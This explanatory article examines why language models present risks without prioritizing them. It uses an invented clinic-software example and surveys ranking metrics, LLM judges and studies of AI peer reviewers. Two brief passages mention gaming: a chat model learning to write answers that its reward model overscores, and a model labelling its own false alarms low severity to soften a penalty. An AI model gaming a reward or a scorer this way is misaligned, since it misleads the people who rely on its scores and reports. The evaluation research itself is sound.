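# Why language models list risks evenly instead of prioritizing them

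## What does it mean to list risks evenly?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked what could go wrong with a plan, they often answer with a list. An *even list* gives the reader no usable sign of which concerns matter more. For example, a flaw that would ruin the plan and a passing nuisance might each get two sentences in the same tone. *Prioritization* means showing which concerns matter most. The evidence that current models list evenly by habit is mixed, and much of it comes from peer review, medicine and code review rather than everyday advice.

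Suppose a clinic is moving its patient records to new software and asks a model what could go wrong. The model names six risks. The figures in this example are invented, and a real clinic would know them only roughly.

| Risk | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested backups | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | 51% |
| Bug in the dosage fields | 2% | $1,500,000 | $30,000 | 38% |
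| Vendor delay | 40% | $8,000 | $3,200 | 4% |
| Poor staff training | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 | 4% |
| Licence overrun | 30% | $6,000 | $1,800 | 2% |
| Complaints about the screen layout | 80% | $500 | $400 | 1% |
| Total | | | $78,400 | |

*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. The backups and the dosage bug together account for $70,000 of the $78,400 total expected loss, about 89%. An even list gives each of the six risks the same attention, so these two together get a third of it, as much as the licence overrun and the complaints about the screen layout.

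Neither probability nor cost alone would produce this order. Sorting by probability puts the layout complaints first and the dosage bug last. Sorting by *severity*, meaning how bad the outcome is if the concern comes true, puts the dosage bug above the backups. Using dollars is also a simplification. A wrong dose can injure a patient, and a clinic might reasonably refuse to weigh that against licence fees, in which case the dosage bug goes first regardless of the calculation.

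One project's outcome is poor evidence about whether its list of risks had the right priorities. The clinic's two big risks will probably not happen. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%. So a manager who spends the week before the move on backups will most likely find that the backups made no difference and that some receptionists are irritated, and may conclude that the advice was wrong.

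### Where an answer can show priority

A written answer can show priority through the items it includes, their order, the space and emphasis each one gets, and any explicit weights or recommendation.

Inclusion is the easiest of these to overlook, but listing an item at all implies that it deserves the reader's time. The US government's plain-language guidance, *Use lists*, says to use lists to highlight important information, "not to overemphasize trivial matters". By that standard, the screen layout perhaps should not be on the clinic's list.

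Readers cannot reliably tell from a list's order which risks matter most. *Strategic Stories*, a 1998 article by Shaw, Brown and Bromiley about business planning at the manufacturer 3M, points out that a list can express only one of three relationships among its items at a time: sequence in time, priority, or simple membership in a set. A writing guide from the Walton College of Business explains that numbers can mark either steps or importance, so a clinic manager who sees "1. Vendor delay" cannot tell whether the delay is the worst problem or just the earliest. Bullets show priority even less clearly, and the Michigan Bar Journal advises lawyers to think twice about using them when the items have a rank order. Order helps readers who know it is meant as a ranking, and a short note such as "most serious first" is enough to tell them.

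An answer can also show which risks matter most through space and emphasis, for example by spending three paragraphs on the backups and five words on the layout. Length is an imperfect sign too, because some grave risks take very little explaining ("nobody has ever restored one of these backups") and some small ones take a lot. Bold type doesn't show priority if every item has it. Shaw and his co-authors print part of a real 3M plan that lists a cut of exactly three head-office jobs beside "Continue to reduce factory costs", as if the two were the same size. They argue that the managers who wrote the plan were competent and could probably have supplied the missing detail if asked. Their evidence is Shaw's experience of reading hundreds of plans, not an experiment, but it raises the possibility that models, too, may list risks evenly even when they could identify the one that matters most.

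The most direct way to prioritize risks is with numbers, labels such as high and low, or a recommendation, such as not switching over until someone has restored a backup. European Union securities law comes close to requiring this. A company that offers securities to the public must publish a prospectus and, under the rules reproduced by Better Regulation, assess each risk by its probability and the expected size of the damage, much like the clinic's table. The company must sort the risks into a limited number of categories and may label each one low, medium or high. Within each category, the law firm Ashurst explains, the most material risks come first. An amendment relaxes this to require only that the presentation be consistent with the company's assessment, though Ashurst expects little change in practice. Even under the stricter wording, the ordering applies only within categories, so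 an investor who reads the top legal risk and the top financial risk cannot tell which is worse unless the company has used the optional labels.

An answer can do well in one of these places and badly in another. A reply to the clinic might put all six risks in the right order but emphasize them equally, with two equally grave sentences for each. Another might open with vendor delay, move on to training and licences, and mention only under its fifth heading that the clinic must not go live without a tested backup. The order is poor, but a reader who gets that far has the most useful sentence in the answer. A third reply might label every risk "high", which gives explicit weights without prioritizing anything. A finding that models put the important concern first is therefore about order, and doesn't show whether the reader could tell that the concern was important.

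### Three things easily confused with even weighting

Omitting a major risk is a different failure from listing risks evenly. A manager with some experience can still pick the backups out of an even list, but if the model never mentions them, the clinic overlooks $40,000 of expected loss, however well the other five risks are ordered. The usual measure of omission is *coverage*, the share of relevant points that an answer mentions. Coverage counts every point equally, so it doesn't show whether leaving something out was a mistake or a form of prioritization. A reply that omits only the backups covers five of the six risks, or 83%, but misses half the expected loss. One that names only the backups and the dosage bug covers 33% of the risks but accounts for 89% of the expected loss.

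A model can also be well calibrated without ranking risks by how bad they are. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. The six probabilities in the clinic's table average 37%. If a model assigned 37% to every one of them, then across many clinics like this one, 37% of the risks it named would come true. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to worry about. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a model's confidence in its own answers. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy yields a calibration error of zero but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. This is about as close as the research on confidence comes to a numerical even list, but the paper is about correct and incorrect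 answers, so applying it to risks in a plan is an analogy.

A model can also rank the risks correctly but get their probabilities wrong. Suppose it halves every probability in the table. The order stays the same, but the expected loss from the backups falls from $40,000 to $20,000. If a proper test costs $25,000 and would remove the risk, the clinic now has a reason to skip a test that is worth paying for. Rescaling the probabilities can't fix a bad ranking, either. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which looks at models' confidence in African languages, notes that any correction that keeps the order of the confidence scores leaves the quality of the ranking unchanged.

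*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested how well models assign probabilities to scientific hypotheses when they see evidence. The models ranked hypotheses better than chance, but the probabilities they stated were too high or too low and took only a handful of distinct values. Prompting modestly improved the calibration but made the ranking worse. The clinic can use the ranking alone to decide which problem to look at first, but it also needs the probabilities to decide how much to spend on that problem or whether to cancel the move.

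### How a chat model is made

Most explanations of even lists point to some stage of training. A chat model's first stage is *pretraining*, in which developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model and describes it as generally unsuited to specific, practical tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France. It might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it is extending a pattern rather than answering the question.

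Developers fix this in post-training. They first show the model many examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the format. This step is called instruction tuning. Next they collect *preference data*, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one a person or another model preferred. The labeler may also rate how strong the preference was, from much better to much worse, but developers commonly reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert stresses that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one and need not be correct. The basic label also leaves out the reason for the choice, so if a labeler prefers one reply to the clinic over another, the data don't show whether the backups, the tone or the tidy headings decided it.

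A *reward model* is a model that developers train on this preference data to score answers. In its standard form it gives the whole answer one number, which has to combine the labelers' views on order, emphasis and missing risks. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the chat model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what people want, so with enough of this training the chat model will learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly.

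This recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. It is now one part of a much larger process. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, was trained on about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then teaching one final model to imitate them all, though Lambert finds that recipes still vary widely.

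People have also handed much of the judging to *LLM judges*, which are large language models (LLMs) that grade or compare answers. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. One widely used judging prompt lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider, and also includes an instruction to ignore length.

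For questions with no checkable answer, developers increasingly have the judge work from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. In one format, which Lambert reproduces from work on science questions, each criterion is essential, important or optional and has a weight from one to five, while common pitfalls have negative weights. A rubric for the clinic might give five points for naming the untested backups and one for mentioning the screen layout. Such weights can reward an answer for including the right things, but they reward it for telling the reader which things matter only if someone wrote a criterion for that.

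Lambert also compares two versions of one Tülu 3 model, the first with instruction tuning only and the second with preference tuning added (by a method that learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model). He asks both what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The earlier version answers in four paragraphs and lists the method's difficulties in a single sentence near the end. The later version gives a longer answer with a section headed "Challenges", which has four numbered items, each consisting of a bold label and one sentence. This list looks even, but so was the earlier version's sentence, which gave a reader no way to tell which difficulty was the worst. In this one example, preference tuning made an already even list longer and its evenness easier to see.

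## How can the quality of prioritization be measured?

Researchers need a score they can apply to thousands of answers if they want to find out how common even lists are, or whether one model ranks concerns better than another. Most existing scores measure which concerns an answer includes or their order, and almost none measure emphasis. The clinic example is useful for comparing these scores because its figures are invented, so the right order is certain.

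### Comparing an order with known losses

The most direct measure is the share of the total expected loss that the first *k* items account for, where *k* is the number of items the reader will act on. If a manager has time for two problems, the first two items should be the two largest risks, but their order matters little. When a reply lists the clinic's risks in the right order, the first item accounts for 51% of the expected loss, the first two for 89% and the first three for 93%. The averages for a random order are 17%, 33% and 50%.

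Small errors in the estimates also have little effect on this measure. If the true probability of the dosage bug were 3% instead of 2%, its expected loss would rise to $45,000 and it would rank above the backups. The same two risks would still lead the list, together making up 91% of the total. However, the measure needs a probability and a cost for every risk, and few real datasets have them.

*Rank correlation* requires knowing only the correct order of the risks. The clinic's six risks form 15 pairs. One common version, Kendall's tau, subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divides by 15. It runs from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the exact reverse. A wrongly ordered pair lowers the score by the same amount whether it contains the two smallest risks or a large one and a small one.

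*Normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) gives more weight to the top of the list. It comes from web search, and *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) explains that search users are less likely to look at a result the further down it is. The usual formula divides each item's value, here its expected loss, by the base-2 logarithm of the item's position plus one. This divisor is 1 for the first position, 1.58 for the second, 2 for the third and 3 for the seventh. The formula then adds up the results and divides by the total for the best possible order, so a perfectly ordered list scores 1.

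The table applies all three measures to the clinic's risks.

| Order of the six risks | Loss covered by first two | Kendall's tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected loss (correct) | 89% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, but layout above licences | 89% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Correct, but vendor delay above dosage bug | 55% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| By severity | 89% | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Random (average) | 33% | 0.00 | 0.69 |
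| By probability | 4% | −0.60 | 0.49 |

The second and third orders have the same Kendall's tau, although only the third puts a $30,000 risk below a $3,200 one. NDCG separates them, but its discount falls fastest between the first and second positions. As a result, sorting by severity, which only swaps the top two risks, lowers NDCG about as much as putting vendor delay above the dosage bug. More worryingly, sorting by probability (the last row) puts the backups fifth and the dosage bug last, which is about the worst possible order for six risks, yet it still scores nearly half marks.

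None of the three measures accounts for emphasis, so a reply that puts all six risks in the correct order but describes them with equal emphasis would score perfectly on all three.

### The PRISM benchmark

The fullest attempt to score prioritization in criticism comes from peer review. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automated reviews of 600 machine-learning papers, 200 from each of three major conferences. The human reviews are the ones the conferences received, and the paper cites estimates that about a fifth of recent reviews involved some AI help. The automated reviews come from five research systems built to review papers. Some are models trained on reviews, and others guide an ordinary model through a series of prompts. Four of the five run on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

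A paper's full set of flaws is unknown, so Phan and colleagues pooled all the flaws that its human and automated reviewers had raised. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracted the flaws from the reviews, merged duplicates, checked each flaw against the manuscript, discarded the invalid ones and labeled the rest critical or minor. Because the pool includes flaws raised only by automated reviewers, an automated reviewer gets credit for a real flaw that no human noticed. Each review then receives a recall score and a prioritization score. Recall is the share of the pooled flaws that the review found, calculated separately for critical and minor flaws.

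The prioritization score is a form of NDCG. A critical flaw has a weight *w* of 2 and a minor flaw a weight of 1. The score is the sum of *w* / log₂(position + 1) over the valid flaws in the review, divided by the same sum with all the critical flaws first. In the paper's example, a review lists a minor flaw, a critical one, another minor one and another critical one, in that order. Its sum is 1 + 1.262 + 0.5 + 0.861 = 3.623. The ideal order gives 4.193, so the review scores 0.864.

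| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Prioritization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 0.311 | 0.253 | 0.975 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.969 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.231 | 0.967 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.470 | 0.972 |
| SEA-E | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.984 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.316 | 0.977 |

SEA-E has the best prioritization score but the worst record of finding critical flaws, missing four out of five. This is possible because the score covers only the flaws that a review mentions, so omitting a flaw doesn't lower it.

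The researchers also tested two general-purpose models on 60 of the papers, giving each model the manuscript and a single prompt, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.949, the lowest of any reviewer on those papers, while Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.970 and the human reviews scored 0.981. But DeepSeek was among the best at finding critical flaws, with a recall of 0.685.

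PRISM also includes something close to a measure of emphasis, separate from its prioritization score. The judge sorted each review's supporting points by topic. Clarity and presentation accounted for 26% of the points in TreeReview's reviews, compared with about 10% in the human reviews, yet TreeReview scored slightly higher on prioritization. A review can put its most serious point first and still spend a quarter of its points on presentation.

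Phan and colleagues decline to rank reviewers by prioritization ("we draw no ranking conclusion from it") because every reviewer scores close to the maximum and the small differences are unstable. When the researchers ran the same prompts again on 30 papers, the new ranking of the six kinds of reviewer barely correlated with the old one (Kendall's tau was 0.067).

Changing the judge moved the scores much further, but not because of how the reviews ordered flaws. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge, on 150 papers, the human reviews fell to 0.902 and CycleReviewer to 0.783. The judges differed on which flaws they marked valid, and a review with no valid flaws scores zero. Reviews with at least one valid flaw still scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so CycleReviewer's average implies that about a fifth of its reviews scored zero because GPT-5.6-Sol marked none of their flaws valid.

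### Why a bad order still scores well

Scores crowd near the maximum partly because of PRISM's formula. The figures below come from applying the formula to a review with four critical and four minor flaws, and do not appear in the paper.

If every flaw had a weight of 1, the first four positions would contribute 2.562 to the sum and the last four 1.392. The ideal order therefore gives 2 × 2.562 + 1.392 = 6.52. The reverse order, with every minor flaw ahead of every critical one, gives 2.562 + 2 × 1.392 = 5.35, so its score is 5.35 / 6.52, or about 0.82.

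| Weights (critical, minor) | Exact reverse order | Random order (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1, as in PRISM | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The weights explain much of this. If a critical flaw counts only twice as much as a minor one, putting them in the wrong order lowers the score only slightly. In the clinic's table, by comparison, the largest expected loss is 100 times the smallest. The slow discount explains the rest, since a list that puts all the minor flaws first still scores 0.54 even when they count for nothing.

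A review that raises only one valid flaw, or several of the same severity, automatically gets a perfect prioritization score of 1, because every order is ideal. In one of PRISM's case studies, all 20 valid flaws in the paper are minor, so any review that raised at least one of them would score 1. Reviewers that find few flaws will get a perfect score this way more often, which may have helped SEA-E.

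The problem persists in longer lists. With 50 critical and 50 minor flaws, the exact reverse order scores about 0.86. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the usual logarithmic discount, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method as the number of items grows. They also prove that, given enough data, the better of two substantially different methods still consistently scores higher, even though both scores are close to 1.

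A small gap near the top of the scale can therefore be meaningful. On a list of four critical and four minor flaws, random order scores only 0.09 below perfect order. The gap between DeepSeek and the human reviews was 0.032, which would be over a third of that difference. This comparison is only a rough guide, because real reviews contain other mixtures of flaws and 60 papers is a small sample. Still, it means that near-identical PRISM scores are weak evidence that models order their concerns as well as people do.

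Rescaling the score for each list, so that random order scores 0 and perfect order scores 1, would make it more informative. So would a steeper discount. Dividing each flaw's weight (10 or 1) by its position lowers the score for the reverse order of the same eight flaws to 0.39. Wang and colleagues find that discounts much steeper than this can't consistently distinguish between ranking methods, but their result concerns very large datasets and is unlikely to matter for a list of eight risks.

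### Weighting findings by severity

Code review, in which a model comments on proposed changes to a program, has traditionally been scored differently. The main complaint there is about what reviewers include. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and best practices and too little on correctness and security. A score that counts all valid comments equally would not penalize this imbalance.

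The standard score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and *precision* (the share of a model's findings that are real), so a model needs both to do well. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, also calculate a severity-weighted version, in which critical findings have a weight of 4, high 2, medium 1 and low 0.5.

Suppose the clinic's backups and dosage bug are critical, the layout complaints are low, and the other three risks are medium. The weights add up to 11.5. A reply that names only the two critical risks has a plain F1 of 0.50, because it found two of six, but a weighted F1 of 0.82. A reply that names only the other four has a plain F1 of 0.80 and a weighted F1 of 0.47. Weighting therefore ranks the first reply higher, as most readers would want.

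The same reversal occurred with real models. Kumar and colleagues tested five models on 150 code changes, 100 with artificial bugs and 50 from real projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on plain F1 (0.365 to 0.343) but lower on severity-weighted F1 (0.485 to 0.543). Haiku reported more findings and caught more bugs, but a larger share of Sonnet's findings were correct. The paper's main conclusion, that the smaller model is the better reviewer, is based on plain F1 and other measures that ignore severity.

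Weighted F1 can show whether a model included the right findings, but shuffling them would leave the score unchanged. It also depends on someone having labeled the severity of each bug correctly. For the 50 real changes, the researchers located each bug by the lines that a later fix had altered, which is decent evidence of where the bug was but not of how severe it was. False alarms are also hard to weight because an imaginary bug has no true severity. If the scorer uses the model's own labels, the model can reduce the penalty for its false alarms by labeling them all low severity.

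Benchmarks also define the labels differently. A prompt in *CR-Bench* (2026) reserves "high" for crashes and security problems and assigns data corruption and incorrect behavior to "medium". The clinic's dosage bug would be medium on that scale, although it's the risk most likely to hurt a patient. PRISM calls a flaw critical if fixing it would take new experiments, revised proofs or changes to the paper's central claims, and minor if editing the text would fix it. These definitions are closer to measuring the effort of repair than the harm. By analogy, untested backups would be minor if someone could test them in an afternoon.

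### Agreement on severity labels

If a model attaches labels such as "critical" to its concerns, a researcher can compare them with an expert's labels. The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Twenty experienced researchers labeled flaws from 30 of the PRISM papers, and their kappa with the LLM judge on severity was 0.347. If the researchers and the judge had each used both labels equally often, this would mean they agreed on about 67% of flaws, compared with 50% by chance. The paper also reports that all the labels were within one step of each other, but this is always true when there are only two labels.

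The kappa compares experts with the LLM judge, so it doesn't show how well experts agree among themselves. Phan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers disagreed on such matters too. They also recalculated the results using the experts' severity labels instead of the judge's, and only systems that were already statistically tied changed rank. The weak agreement is therefore little reason to doubt PRISM's comparisons between systems, but more reason to doubt any claim that a particular flaw in a paper is critical.

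Kappa at least registers a rater who is consistently too harsh. Rank correlation does not. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, demonstrated how much this can hide by having 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. He measured both how well each model's marks correlated with human marks and how harshly it marked overall. (Testing specialists call this harshness "severity", but it has nothing to do with how bad a risk is.)

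On the Portuguese essays, the models' marks correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 below it, although their correlations were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. On the English essays, the most lenient and harshest models differed by 15 to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared the typical spread, which was 8 to 15 times as wide among the models.

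Differences in level matter when scores are compared with a cutoff. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, 56% of all the essays would have passed by the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher models. Similarly, if a clinic decides to postpone its move when any risk scores above 7 out of 10, the outcome could depend more on which model it asked than on the state of its backups. Grading essays is a different task from rating risks, and the evidence here includes no comparable audit of risk ratings, but the statistical point applies to any set of scores.

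A constant bias is fairly easy to correct. Subtracting each model's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human marks, cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. Using only ten essays cut it to 167. Most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about individual essays.

Compression is harder to fix and more closely related to the problem of even lists. The models bunched their marks together on two of the four sets of English essays, treating weak essays more generously than strong ones. They did not do this on another set, and they did the opposite on the last. A model that rated the clinic's risks 7.5, 7.4, 7.3, 7.2, 7.1 and 7.0, in the correct order, would have a perfect rank correlation, but its reader would still have something very close to an even list.

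### Whose ranking counts as correct?

All of these measures compare an answer with a standard, but most real plans have no agreed standard. Reviewers of the same paper rarely even raise the same points. In PRISM, 84% of the flaws that humans raised were each raised by only one reviewer. The LLM judge upheld 94% of those, so most were apparently real problems that the other reviewers had missed or not thought worth mentioning. The pool also leaves out any flaw that nobody raised.

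Actual outcomes would be a better standard, but they take a long time to collect. If the dosage bug has a probability of 2%, a researcher would have to follow about 50 clinics to expect to see it once. Researchers could also infer from people's decisions how much worse they consider one mistake than another. Or they could ask experts for probabilities and severities and calculate the ranking from the answers.

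Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took the third route with 272 experts and 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's ratings and reasons, a procedure called the Delphi method. For each risk in their field, they spread their probability over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The average of these ratings is the risk's expected severity. Because it already includes probability, it is closer to the clinic's expected loss than to severity in the ordinary sense.

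| Risk | Expected severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These are the top five, and they are practically tied. The order also appears to differ between the two columns. Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems) ties for first on expected severity but ranks fourth of the five on probability of catastrophe.

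The columns can diverge partly because averaging treats the steps between levels as equal when the differences in harm are not. The study defines "substantial" financial harm (level 3) as $1 million to $100 million and "severe" harm (level 4) as $100 million to $10 billion. Suppose, in an example not drawn from the study's data, that one risk is equally likely to cause $10 million or $1 billion in damage, while another has a 75% chance of causing $10 million and a 25% chance of causing $100 billion. Both average 3.5 on the five-point scale, so a list based on that average would rank them equally. But the expected loss is about $0.5 billion from the first and about $25 billion from the second, 50 times as much.

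The experts also had to combine money with nine other areas of harm, including physical harm, democratic norms and privacy, according to the project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across areas, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

The ranking also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI was 20th by expected severity but came 8th when the researchers asked all the experts to pick their three biggest concerns. The researchers suggest that risks outside a person's specialty may stand out more, or that people care about things the severity scale leaves out. On the assumption that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%, while environmental harm,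 which is not among the top five in the table, was at 12%, level with dangerous capabilities and weapons. Similarly, untested backups are a clinic's biggest risk only until someone tests them, so the correct order depends on whether the question is what to fix first or what will still be dangerous afterwards.

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Checking the probabilities would require outcomes and a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. The study also illustrates the problem with treating a ranking as an answer key. If a model put false information first and dangerous capabilities fifth, rank correlation would count every pair involving either of them, or nearly every pair, as an error because of a difference of 0.05 on a five-point scale. Giving those five risks equal space would fairly reflect what the experts said.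 A usable standard therefore has to record how far apart the concerns are as well as their order. A model should lose marks for giving equal weight to the clinic's backups and screen layout, but not for declining to separate risks that experts can't separate either.

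## Do current models put the most important concerns first?

The evidence that current models treat concerns evenly is strongest for how much emphasis they give each concern and weakest for the order they list them in. People who read AI-written peer reviews say the reviews overemphasize minor issues. Yet in the most detailed comparison, the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were on average more significant than those of the best human reviewer. In medicine and code review, models miss many serious problems, but missing a problem is different from giving it the same weight as a minor one. The main evidence on order comes from PRISM, in which Phan and colleagues found that both human and automated reviewers put critical flaws first, although its scores barely differ between good and bad orders.

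A model's *default behavior* here is how it presents concerns when the prompt doesn't ask it to rank them or tell it what to weigh. Few studies isolate this behavior, because researchers usually specify a format, a number of points or a level of thoroughness, and any of these can make a list more or less even.

### Which criticisms AI reviewers include

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the correct ones as significant (2), marginal (1), such as a typo, or not worth including (0), and judged whether the reviewer had given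 enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. These judgments measure how much of a review goes to points that matter, regardless of where those points appear.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct points (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
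| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human, but fewer of their correct points were trivial. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant.

A cap on the number of criticisms probably helped the models. The researchers told them to make at most five, and they averaged 4.2, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues call the cap "a stricter bar for AI", but it may make prioritizing easier, because a reviewer limited to five points has to choose among them, while a human with no limit can also list minor problems such as typos.

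The same paper contains some evidence on whether the cap mattered, this time with a model as the judge. When the researchers allowed GPT-5.4 up to fifteen criticisms instead of five, it averaged 7.4 per paper instead of 3.6, and the share that was correct, significant and well supported stayed at about 95%. A model with a strong habit of padding its lists would presumably have used more of the allowance. But a separate reviewing tool that ran Claude Opus 4.7 without a cap produced 18.6 criticisms per paper, and only 58% met the standard, compared with 71% for the same model in the researchers' own system with a cap of five. The two tools also differ in other ways, so the cap may not be the reason.

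The scientists' written comments are less favorable. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 remarks about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, and the two most common complaints concerned severity. In 54 remarks, the scientists said the AI reviewer had criticized something their field accepts as normal, and in 46 they said its demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep that material internal.

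The ratings and the comments don't contradict each other, because a model can choose more significant points on average and still exaggerate particular ones. But the comments can't show how often models exaggerate. They were optional, and the researchers did not classify complaints about human reviewers in the same way. Some complaints may also reflect differences between experts, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

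Human reviewers also seem more willing than models to question the point of a paper. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The human reviewers more often raised "higher-order" weaknesses, such as problems with a paper's framing or contribution. A prompt that stressed these issues narrowed some gaps between the models and the humans but widened others. The equivalent for the clinic would be asking whether it needs new software at all, because the answer could make all six risks irrelevant.

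### Criticism of the appendix

The study closest to ordinary chatbot use also tests inclusion. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) gave recent papers to two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) to review. They are the newest models in any of these studies. The prompt contained little more than the name of the conference. An appendix holds supporting material after the main text, and conferences usually don't limit its length.

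When the models reviewed 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62.0% of the weaknesses they raised involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2020 to 2023, before AI help was common. The older GPT-5's share was below 30%, so the tendency seems to have grown as models improved.

The headline figures overstate the difference, because the researchers counted a weakness if any part of its evidence came from the appendix. Only 14.2% of the models' weaknesses came from the appendix alone, compared with 4.4% of the humans', so most of the 62% also concerned the main text. One weakness in an AI review, for instance, was that an equation in the main text used a different weight from the one reported in the appendix. That mismatch could be a typo or a sign that the experiment did not test the stated method.

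A problem's location in a document is also a poor guide to its severity. If page 40 of the clinic's plan disclosed that nobody had ever restored a backup, a good adviser would mention it first. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether the criticisms were correct or useful. The models and humans also reviewed different papers from different years, with appendices of at least 15 pages for the models and at least 10 for the humans. Human reviewers may have lacked the time to read the appendices.

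The humans' appendix-related criticisms were not obviously more important than the models'. About 32% of the humans' concerned presentation, compared with 2% of the models'. Under 2% of each group's criticisms concerned the paper's core idea. The models mostly questioned methods, results and analysis, often by asking for more experiments or statistical checks.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models "seem to weigh every line equally". The stronger evidence for this is where criticism appears in a paper. Humans focused their criticism on the first five pages, where authors explain what they are doing and why, and made almost none by the end of the appendix. The models rarely criticized the opening pages but were still finding faults after page 30. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding about higher-order weaknesses. The page pattern shows that models spread their attention widely, but not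 whether their reviews presented a fault on page 30 and one in the main results as equally important.

### Emphasis on minor issues

The best evidence on emphasis comes from a trial at another AI conference, AAAI-26. The organizers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labeled AI review alongside its human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers. Each of the 5,834 responses was about a single review, and 2,009 were about AI reviews.

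Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a five-point scale, the AI reviews led by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and by 0.48 for thoroughness. But respondents also rated them more likely to overemphasize minor issues, by 0.38 points, the largest of their three disadvantages. In written comments, people also complained that the reviews were too long and did not prioritize issues well by significance.

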